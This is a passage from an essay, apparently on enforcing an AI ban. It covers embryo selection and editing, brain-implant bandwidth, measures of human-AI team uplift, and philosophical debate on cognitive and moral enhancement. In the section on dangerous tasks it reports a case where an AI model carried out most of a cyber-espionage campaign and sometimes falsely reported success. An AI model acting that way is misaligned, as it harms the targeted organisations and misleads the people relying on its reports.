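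A couple could gain more by repeating the selection. In vitro gametogenesis would make eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, and SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* (2026) describes it as a way to enlarge the pool of embryos. It would also allow several generations of selection in the laboratory before anyone is born. Technicians would select the best embryo, derive eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with those of another selected embryo, and start again. Each later round would start from selected embryos, so the gains would add up. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would give about 36 points at an R² of 0.19.

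That figure is optimistic because selection uses up some of the genetic variation it depends on. Each round also reshuffles DNA, which separates the variants in the score from the ones that affect the brain and makes the score less accurate. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but the human version is still experimental, and cells kept in culture for several generations pick up mutations.

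Inbreeding is another problem, because combining two embryos from the same couple would mean breeding siblings. To avoid this through all five rounds, the laboratory would need embryos from 16 unrelated couples. Each of those 32 people would contribute only about 3% of the final child's DNA, so many who want a child of their own would presumably refuse.

Editing avoids this problem because it changes the DNA of the couple's own embryo. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the effects of editing many variants at once. They studied diseases and their risk factors, not intelligence. In their model, editing ten variants reduced the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. Ten edits also moved average blood pressure and average fasting glucose by about one standard deviation each. Visscher and colleagues think it could become technically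 possible to edit tens or hundreds of such variants in about 30 years.

These results don't carry over directly to intelligence, since some of the largest came from rare, unusually protective variants. Visscher and colleagues say that a typical common variant changes height by 1.5% of a standard deviation or less. An equally strong variant for intelligence would add about 0.2 IQ points per copy, so a gain of 30 points would take well over a hundred changes to a person's DNA, and the real number would probably be larger.

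Nobody yet knows which variants to change. Embryo selection can rely on a variant that merely lies near a causal one, because the embryo usually inherits both, but editing only the nearby variant has no effect. In the model for heart disease, ten correct edits cut the risk 32-fold, but the reduction was only 9.5-fold if the two that seemed most important were not causal. Editing tools can also alter DNA in the wrong place. Many variants affect several traits, so a change that improves one may harm another. An embryo with very many changes might not survive.

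In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. China imprisoned him, and other scientists called for a moratorium. His edits were meant to prevent one infection, which is far simpler than changing hundreds of variants for intelligence.

A child selected in 2027 will reach 20 in the late 2040s and would probably need several more years of training to contribute to advanced research. If large-scale editing arrives around 2055, as Visscher and colleagues think possible, the first adults it produces would appear in about 2075. Researchers can test a drug's effects on the day someone takes it, but they must wait two decades to test a genetic method's effects on an adult. This delay would give an enforcer time to prepare, though the children would already be adults by the time it saw the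 results.

### What parents can buy in 2026

American companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence. Nucleus launched its service in June 2025 with the slogan "Have your best baby", and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that the company's service included predictions of intelligence in December 2026. The journalist Devlin reports that a competitor, Herasight, charges $50,000. Capalbo and colleagues noted in 2024 that embryo testing in the United States was unregulated. According to an opinion piece in Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before anyone uses it, and little compels companies to reveal the research behind their services.

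American professional bodies have objected, but they can't prohibit anything. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a service, because there isn't enough evidence that it works and is safe. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an industry self-regulator, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. It recommended that the company change or drop some of its advertising. Nucleus said it would appeal.

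Britain prohibits clinics from offering polygenic tests on embryos. In *Genetics*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Merron (2025) explained that clinics may test embryos only when there is a significant risk of serious disability or illness. A clinic that offered polygenic tests could lose its licence and face criminal charges, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, Thompson, the head of the country's fertility regulator, says there is no convincing evidence that the tests work.

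British patients can get around the ban by sending their embryos' genetic data to an American company, which returns the scores. They have a legal right to the data, and Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* describes a case in which a laboratory had to hand it over. The law prevents only their own doctors from helping them interpret the results. When the patients return to the clinic and ask for a particular embryo, the doctor may not know why.

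### What an enforcer could detect

Drugs are the easiest to detect. *The Issue of "Smart Drugs" on the Example of Modafinil* (2025) describes how laboratories can identify modafinil in biological samples. Traces can remain for several days, while methylphenidate leaves the blood sooner. Sports authorities already ban stimulants like these, according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, so an enforcer could copy their testing system. But the enforcer couldn't tell from a positive result why somebody took the drug. A student using methylphenidate to revise and a patient taking it for an attention disorder can have the same amount in their blood, and the enforcer would need the patient's prescription to tell them apart.

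Embryo selection leaves no physical trace, because the child's DNA is a combination the parents could have produced without it. A high polygenic score would not prove selection either. For an average couple, the best of ten embryos would be expected to have a score that about one person in seven reaches by chance. An IQ test would be even less useful, because the child's expected IQ is 107.

The enforcer would therefore have to rely on records, which the British case shows can be incomplete. Clinics routinely ask patients whether they prefer a particular embryo, and patients don't have to explain their choice. The embryologist Cristina Hickman raised this problem with the regulator. Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports that she doubts a judge would force a patient who had asked for embryo number one to accept number three. To find out about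 the selection, an enforcer would need access to the American company's files or the patient's email.

The more powerful methods would be easier to detect, but only if the enforcer had DNA from the parents as well as the child. After five rounds of laboratory selection, a child would share so little DNA with any of the founders that a routine parentage test would fail, though it would also fail for a child conceived with a donated egg and sperm. An edited child might have two copies of a variant that neither parent carries, which inheritance can't explain. Every child has several dozen new mutations, but they are scattered almost at random, so a hundred changes that all favoured intelligence would stand out. A careful editor could hide many of the edits by using only variants that at least one parent already had.

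## Measuring what implants and AI assistants add

Drugs and genes act on the brain itself, while an implant gives the brain another way to exchange signals with a machine. Most of what the implant's user can then do depends on the machine. An enforcer would need to measure separately how much information passes through the implant and how much ability the AI at the other end supplies. Measuring only the implant would miss everyone who reaches the same AI through a keyboard.

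### From brain activity to words on a screen

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, the electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons, and the system samples each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software filters out noise and, every 20 milliseconds, reduces the samples from each electrode to two numbers, which measure how often the voltage crossed a threshold and how strong the signal was. This gives 512 numbers for each 20-millisecond interval.

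A neural network converts these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, plus silence, and updates them every 80 milliseconds. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sentence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser that imitates the man's old voice can read them out. He can correct a sentence by looking at buttons or moving a cursor. The network trains on sentences he confirms and keeps adjusting during the day because the signals drift.

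The trained software alone reduces nearly 8 million samples a second to less than one word a second, but it is small by the standards of an AI ban. Training it took 24 to 36 hours on a single consumer graphics card. That is at most about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1% of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft.

The language models also make the output fluent, which can hide mistakes. The man rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", but a reader could not tell which of those words he had intended.

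Cursor implants work much the same way, but the decoder produces movements and clicks. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink, the brain-implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has trained a general model on more than 50,000 hours of use by its trial participants. Its decoders can now keep working for weeks instead of days, and some participants calibrate for ten minutes weekly instead of daily. In one demonstration, the cursor jumped straight to the target the software predicted the user wanted. These improvements came from better software, with no change to the electrodes.

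### Why writing to the brain is harder

A decoder can work without anyone understanding how the brain encodes words, because it needs only a pattern that reliably appears when the person tries to say a word. To put a word in, a device would have to create the right pattern, but an electrode's current excites whatever neurons are near its tip, including some that do unrelated work. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve of deaf people, work partly because the fibres of that nerve lie in order of pitch. Nobody has a similar map for facts or theorems. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes today's speech implants as one-directional, with no stimulation to give the user feedback.

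Skills would be especially hard to write into the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and past practice. Jiang expects that stimulation could speed up learning but not replace it, and leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge.

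A healthy person may gain little from an implant that adds a new input to the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the light receptors in one eye can carry about 1.6 gigabits a second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. People read at only 28 to 45 bits a second. Because the bottleneck is somewhere behind the eye, an implant that sent an AI's answer directly to the visual system would probably be no faster than a screen.

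### Hands, voices and implants in one unit

Speech results come in words per minute and cursor results in bits per second. To compare them, Zheng and Meister treat a word as five characters and a character of English as about 1 bit. A character carries so little because the text before it usually makes it easy to guess. The conversion is then:

Bits per second = words per minute × 5 × 1 ÷ 60 = words per minute ÷ 12

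An advanced typist at 120 words a minute produces 10 bits a second, and a narrator at 160 words a minute produces about 13. The man with the speech implant averaged 56 words a minute in daily use, or 4.7 bits a second. His previous methods, a head-controlled mouse and an interpreter who knew him well, had given him six to seven words a minute.

Card and colleagues report 99.2% word accuracy with their latest decoder, but they measured this in sessions where he repeated sentences from a screen. In those sessions, he reached about 31 words a minute with over 99% accuracy when he made sounds as he tried to speak, and about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy when he only mouthed the words. At home, where he chose his own words, the system got 53% of his sentences entirely right the first time, and he marked about 8% as simply wrong. Some earlier implants were faster but less accurate, including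 one listed in the review of implants that reached 78 words a minute with a quarter of the words wrong.

Another group decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives a top speed of 22 words a minute, or 1.8 bits a second, with 1.6% of words wrong. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the participant with a spinal cord injury set that speed, and the other, who has ALS, was slower.

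For cursors, researchers usually show a grid and ask the user to click one highlighted square after another. If the grid has N squares and the user makes C correct and W wrong clicks in t seconds, then:

Bits per second = log2(N − 1) × (C − W) ÷ t

On a 14-by-14 grid, each correct click counts as log2(195), or 7.6 bits. With his implant, the man in Card and colleagues' study reached 2.9 bits a second on this grid, about one correct click every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he reached 0.8. But on a 6-by-6 grid with larger squares, he reached 2.6 with the eye tracker and 1.7 with the implant. Scores from different grids are therefore hard to compare, even for one person.

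Neuralink's results are much higher. Jin reports a record of 11.32 bits a second in October 2026, which the company says is more than most able-bodied people achieve. In January, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the company had put ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits a second, and several of its 21 participants had already exceeded that range. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for the mouse, while Zheng and Meister list 10 to 12 for the best performance in laboratory movement tasks. The record is impressive for someone who cannot move a hand, but it is within the range that people can reach with their hands.

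| Channel | Source | People | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined typing | Brown University | Best of 2 | 1.8 |
| Implant, cursor | Card and colleagues | 1 | 2.9 |
| Implant, attempted speech | Card and colleagues | 1 | 4.7 |
| Hand, mouse | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* | Group averages | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Hand, mouse | Tesla North | Typical range | 8 to 10 |
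| Hand, keyboard | Zheng and Meister | Advanced typist | 10 |
| Implant, cursor | Jin | Company record | 11.3 |
| Voice | Zheng and Meister | Recommended narration speed | 13 |

The cursor record has a higher bit rate than the keyboard in the table, but each bit measured by pointing produces less text than a bit of English. If the record holder used the cursor to pick letters from a 30-key on-screen keyboard, each correct click would count as log2(29), or 4.9 bits, so 11.3 bits a second would produce 2.3 letters a second. That is 28 words a minute, less than a quarter of the advanced typist's speed.

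No published implant result gives a healthy person more than a keyboard and mouse do, except perhaps a slight advantage in pointing and reaction time. That is a small gain for brain surgery. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) reports that one paralysed participant reacted at least as fast and as precisely in laboratory tests as able-bodied people using a mouse, and later drove a car remotely.

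### Whether a better implant would change this

Zheng and Meister think a brain implant would not make communication much faster. They looked at a wide range of human performances and found that most are near 10 bits a second. A record holder in blindfold Rubik's cube took in the cube at 11.8 bits a second, and a record holder in memorising a pack of cards managed 17.7. Professional players of the video game *StarCraft* act at about 10. Looking at a cube and memorising cards need very little movement, so slow hands can't explain the limit. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* concludes that people would communicate through a brain implant at the same 10 bits a second.

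The figure is rough. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts speech at about 40 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister's own list includes a study of 17 languages that found 39. That study measured how surprising each syllable is given only the one before it, while the estimate of 1 bit per character allows for much more context. Using the higher figure would raise the scores of both voices and speech implants, so at 56 words a minute the implant would still convey information at about a third of a narrator's rate.

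Zheng and Meister suggest that a blind person could do well with a spoken description of a room, since nobody extracts more than a few bits a second from a scene. Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that behaviour is slow but still defends fast implants, replying that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces. That is a good argument for medical research, and it gives an enforcer little to worry about, because a richer experience doesn't by itself help anyone build a superintelligence.

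Jiang raises a more relevant doubt, that measurements of people acting through ordinary bodies cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, which a good enough implant might reach. Jiang considers very large gains unlikely, because the brain evolved to control a body at the body's own pace, and because a person still has to choose and confirm what they want to say. A word can become active in the brain without the person choosing to say it. If an implant sent every such word without waiting for confirmation, output would be faster, but it would no longer be clear that the person had said those words.

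For this reason, figures for hardware can mislead. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of over 200 bits a second. The company played sequences of tones to sheep and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The rate measures how much information the electrodes can pick up, which is useful for designing an implant, but not how fast a user could deliberately express information through it.

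Even a much faster channel would make little difference to someone who works with a capable AI. A 20-word request contains about 100 bits. An advanced typist enters it in 10 seconds, and someone using the speech implant would take 21. If the AI then works on the request for an hour, the 11-second difference hardly matters, and almost everything the person gains comes from the AI.

### Who wants to sell implants to healthy people

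Several companies have announced enhancement as an aim, but all the participants in the implant trials described here have severe disabilities. Neuralink talks about raising the bandwidth between people and machines and about symbiosis with AI. Vance, who has followed the company since 2018, writes in *The Merge* that Musk sees its first implant recipient as a step towards humans and machines becoming one. The company's actual programme is medical, however. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reported the American regulator's permission for the trial on 26 November. A pivotal trial produces the main evidence for a later decision on whether to allow sales. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then and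 that the implant remains experimental.

Paradromics says its purpose is to "restore and enhance human capabilities". In September 2026 it announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neurone disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

Merge Labs is more openly interested in enhancement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company, which announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It says it aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. It plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, and to increase bandwidth by several orders of magnitude while making the devices less invasive. If Zheng and Meister are right, most of that bandwidth would not help a person give instructions any faster.

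A device that needs no surgery would be far easier to sell to healthy people. Subsense, a start-up that futurist Ray Kurzweil now advises, is developing an interface based on nanoparticles that the user inhales through the nose (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Another start-up, Conduit, trains models to turn brain signals recorded from outside the skull into text. Devices outside the skull have so far performed much worse than implants. The Brainfingers headband achieved less than half a bit per second in the comparison with the mouse.

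*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes what Conduit hopes to offer by 2027. A researcher wearing a headband looks at plots, text and equations for ten seconds each. A model turns her vague reactions into three written instructions and automatically sends them to an AI agent, which shares the work among other agents. The instructions total 48 words in 30 seconds, which is 96 words a minute or 8 bits a second, a little slower than the advanced typist. The appeal is that the model puts her thoughts into words for her, using patterns in language and in what she tends to say. Even in this optimistic forecast, the headband only makes it more convenient to instruct the AI agents that do the work.

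### Two ways to measure what an assistant adds

Let H be a person's score on a task when working alone, A the AI's score alone, and T their score together. Two quantities matter:

Gain over the person = T − H

Gain over the better of the two = T − max(H, A)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe two experiments that show the difference between improving on the person alone and improving on whichever of the person and the AI does better alone. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone scored 4 points higher than the pair. In the other, people identified birds in photographs. They scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%, a gain of 9 points on both measures.

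Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. Where the person was the stronger partner, pairs beat the person alone by an average of 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, often because people couldn't tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. Most of these experiments used narrow systems that gave advice on a decision, and they predate today's assistants. The averages are therefore mainly of historical interest, though the pattern of gains and losses has held up better.

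In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the conversation. An AI's score alone is therefore weak evidence of what a particular user will achieve with it.

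Experts can also do worse with AI. The evaluation group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and allowed AI tools on a random half. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that the tools made them 19% slower, though they believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. A follow-up in early 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered it unreliable because many programmers by then avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. Neither trial measured what the AI could do alone, so they only compare people using AI with people working without it.

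### Help with dangerous tasks

On dangerous subjects, results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people without biological training on computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the gain over the better of person and model alone was often negative.

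*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for up to eight weeks. With AI help, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI help raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. A language model can't handle laboratory equipment, so its score alone is effectively zero, and any gain over the person's score alone is also a gain over the better of the two. Because the trial used complete beginners and models from mid-2025, it doesn't rule out a larger effect for trained scientists or with stronger models.

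In cyberattacks, AI may already do more of the work than people. Anthropic (2025), in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, estimated that its model did 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each attack. The model sometimes falsely reported success, so the attackers still needed to check its results. This was a real incident without a comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without the model.

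By late 2026 the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics with little or no human help. A is therefore higher than H on a growing number of tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person in such cases usually makes performance worse. An enforcer could learn most of what it needs to know about unrestricted AI by testing the AI on its own.

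### When a limited AI and an expert pass the line together

An expert may still be better at part of the work than an AI that a ban has kept limited. Suppose a ban prohibits any AI that can complete at least half of a set of research projects on new ways to train AI. Each project has two stages, finding an idea worth trying and turning it into working code. The expert succeeds at finding ideas 90% of the time but at coding only 30% of the time, and the permitted AI's success rates are the reverse.

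Working alone, the expert and the AI each complete 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the projects, well below the line. If the expert finds the ideas and the AI writes the code, they complete 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. An inspector who tested them only separately would have passed them both.

The result depends on dividing the work sensibly. If the pair tossed a coin to decide who did each stage, they would succeed at each stage 60% of the time and complete 36% of the projects, which is again below the line. The calculation also assumes that the expert can explain an idea to the AI without losing anything, and the medical trial shows that this can fail badly.

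There is evidence that such cases occur, mostly from harmless tasks. If the line were set at 85%, the bird experiment would be one of them, because neither the people nor the AI reached 85% alone, but together they scored 90%. In a better-known case from chess, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 online tournament whose field included grandmasters with computers and the powerful chess machine Hydra. The winners' skill was knowing when to trust which program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

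A permanent ban would prevent that last step. If it kept AI at a fixed level, people would have decades to learn where the permitted systems are weak and how to compensate. T could keep rising while A stayed fixed, and a pair that was below the line when the ban began could cross it without any change to the AI.

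## Judging whether enhanced people raise or lower the danger

An enforcer that knows how much ability an enhancement adds still has to judge whether the extra ability makes a catastrophe more likely. Ten extra IQ points could help someone build a forbidden AI or help an inspector catch that person. Philosophers were debating the same problem about weapons a few years before Goertzel proposed his AI Nanny.

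### The perils of cognitive enhancement

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless moral enhancement accompanies it. By moral enhancement they mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, if necessary with drugs or genetic changes. The bioethicist Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, sets out their argument as five claims, which run roughly as follows:

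1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science progresses, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, for example with biological weapons.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do this unless moral enhancement reaches nearly everybody.
4. Nobody can produce moral enhancement on that scale now or in the near future.
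5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement arrives.

The words "in one respect" allow for the possibility that the benefits outweigh the danger. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) deny that they ever wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. Harris had some reason to think they did, because in the original article they called the added risk "unacceptable" unless moral enhancement extended to everyone. They have since suggested that technological progress became bad overall around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means to end worthwhile life on Earth forever, and that it will stay bad overall until people can handle those means responsibly.

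Harris spends most of his effort on the first claim. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris calls this absurd and gives two counterexamples. In 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people, and probably saved all of them in about the same time. Someone could also quickly give 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps.

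Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer has to wait for an emergency, while an attacker can act at any time. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few will ever have a chance to save that many people. Persson and Savulescu also compare a life to a house of cards, because removing one card is enough to bring it down, while keeping it standing means protecting every card. Schuringa's fellow passengers could still die of any other cause after they landed.

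Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument about single acts by single people. But Harris's vaccine example shows that a society that prepares can protect people on the same scale as an attacker could kill them, which matters for a ban. Eradicating smallpox took the World Health Organization ten years and the cooperation of every country, but the protection has lasted for decades. An AI enforcer would be a similarly slow and expensive preparation.

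The third claim fits AI less well than it fits weapons. Someone who releases a plague usually wants people to die, but most people who try to build advanced AI expect to do good, make money or both. Harris makes a similar point about incompetence, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is also dangerous and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is enough. The people who might build dangerous AI probably outnumber the few malevolent people in their argument, and moral enhancement might not stop them. A researcher who believes that a superintelligence would cure every disease could become keener to build one after becoming more altruistic.

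### The cost of waiting for better morals

Fenton (2010) points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that moral enhancement depends on the same science as cognitive enhancement. Nobody yet knows how to make people reliably more altruistic by biological means, and cleverer scientists would probably find out sooner. A malevolent minority may misuse the research if it continues, but stopping it would also prevent the moral enhancement that was supposed to protect everyone.

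She also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. At those odds, the prize would have to be worth half of what the player owns just to break even on average, so refusing is easy. Fenton replies that the gains are large for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops, and that humanity may need enhanced scientists to survive climate change. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help much when either choice could lead to catastrophe.

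Harris argues that while people wait for moral enhancement, others die every day from causes that faster science might have prevented. He doesn't estimate how many, and the number must depend on how much an enhancement contributes to research. Current stimulants do so little for healthy people that banning them would delay few discoveries, if any. But banning a method that could produce thousands of exceptional scientists might lead to a great many preventable deaths.

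In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese (2022) propose a two-stage rule to get out of Fenton's dilemma. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would get the more powerful cognitive enhancements, and psychologists would screen them for destructive intentions. Once moral enhancement was safe and effective, anyone could have cognitive enhancement if they had voluntarily accepted moral enhancement first. They concede that a dangerous researcher might pass the screening and that the enhancements might leak to the public, but they consider these risks smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

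This seems a sensible way to handle weapons, where a screener knows roughly what to look for. It would work less well under an AI ban, because a kind, stable and conscientious person who is sure that their own superintelligence would be safe has no destructive intentions for a psychologist to find.

### Whether clearer thinking improves conduct

Harris believes that cognitive enhancement is one of the best forms of moral enhancement. He argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, and that people can learn these beliefs are false. Education, laws and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism over the past century without any brain interventions. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but point out that people often know what is right and still don't do it. They also suspect that much apparent tolerance would collapse under pressure, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda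 in the 1990s.

Carter and Gordon (2014) argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that nobody can cleanly separate cognitive enhancement from moral enhancement. They say cognitive enhancement aims at a mind that works well, which takes more than knowledge. They imagine a man, Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or make everyday decisions. Derek lacks wisdom, and most philosophers who write about wisdom think a wise person can't also be wicked. If so, an enhancement that makes someone wiser also makes them morally better. Improving a person's moral emotions also means improving some of their judgements, because an emotion such as anger at an injustice involves a judgement that somebody has done wrong.

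This argument is weak because it concerns what enhancement ought to aim at, while the products people can get have narrower effects, on things like memory and test scores. No company sells an enhancement for wisdom. Even if these products don't count as full cognitive enhancements, they would still make some people more capable, and the danger would be the same.

Carter and Gordon's practical suggestion is more useful. They would drop the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and ask how well each enhancement works, what else it changes, whether it makes people treat one another better or worse, and whether it raises the risk that someone will create or use destructive technology. An enforcer could ask those questions about an implant without first classifying it.

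### The same premise applied to AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), has written the most thorough treatment of how it would affect the danger from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* ("X-risk" means existential risk), he starts from almost the same premise as Persson and Savulescu, that it is easier to hurt than to help, but comes to the opposite conclusion. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do next. Good outcomes therefore need more ideas than bad ones, so extra intelligence should be of more help to people pursuing good outcomes.

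He thinks this applies especially to AI because someone who wants to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt. Developers who only want a more powerful AI can learn much of what they need by trial and error, as long as none of the failures kills everyone. People working on safety have to understand the problem before the first dangerous system exists, which takes more brainpower.

Whether the shared premise favours enhancement depends on how close attackers already are to causing the harm. If they can already cause it, extra intelligence adds little to the attack and may add a lot to the defence. But if the harm is just out of reach, extra intelligence may bring it within reach. An effective ban would put superintelligence just out of reach, because the enforcer would have taken away the large computers and anyone who still wanted to build a superintelligence would need a new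 method that worked on much less hardware. Finding that method would take ideas, and under Benson-Tilsen's own reasoning enhanced people would be better at coming up with them.

A ban affects his other arguments less. A million extra geniuses could cure diseases and invent new technologies, which would weaken the main public case for building AI. If amplification were available to everyone, the majority who don't want anyone to build dangerous AI would become better at stopping the minority who do. Cleverer AI researchers might also see the danger sooner, and the rest would find it hard to ignore warnings from a large group of obviously brilliant people. He also briefly applies the reversal test by asking people who oppose raising intelligence whether they would favour lowering it.

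*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason Benson-Tilsen can think of that he might be wrong. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him pause. The first is that amplification could speed up blue-sky AI research more than most other work. Large training runs need money, electricity and chips, all of which governments can find and control. Blue-sky research needs difficult ideas and perhaps an ordinary computer, so it gains more from intelligence and is harder to detect. It also appeals to many very clever people, who often like ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone.

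Regulation would not speed up as much. Passing a law takes explanation, negotiation and time for people to change their minds, and most politicians would be too old to benefit from amplification. Benson-Tilsen compares the possible result to tax evasion and media piracy, where rule-breakers can get far enough ahead that enforcement largely fails. He also suggests that a large number of fairly clever people may help AI development more than safety research, because safety research is harder to divide into separate projects and test by experiment.

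An AI enforcer would change this comparison. It wouldn't have to wait for a parliament to act, and a superintelligence like Tegmark's Gatekeeper would be unlikely to lose track of people just because they had gained 30 IQ points. A simple surveillance network with fixed rules might lose track of them, because each generation of enhanced researchers would be better than the last at inventing methods the network's builders hadn't considered.

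Another of his counterarguments is that amplification might make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Intelligence test scores are the easiest target for anyone designing an enhancement, but the tests don't measure judgement. A commenter on the essay observes that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI, which suggests to the commenter that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen replies that his view now probably depends most on this question.

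The observation is some evidence against the hope that cleverer people will see the danger and act on it. It doesn't show that they would help build a forbidden AI, since most very intelligent people neither act on the danger nor build AI.

### Human motives in a better mind

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they want smarter humans to work on alignment during a halt. They compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell whether they could make gold or only believed they could. An alchemist's mistake did little harm, but a researcher who wrongly believed that a superintelligence was safe could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people might solve alignment if they had years or decades without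 a race.

Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced humans more than AI because they would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. A somewhat cleverer person would still want company, feel guilt and care about their children, while an AI trained to sound friendly may have motives that nobody understands. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the enhanced researchers wouldn't have to become superintelligent, which would strain a human mind far more.

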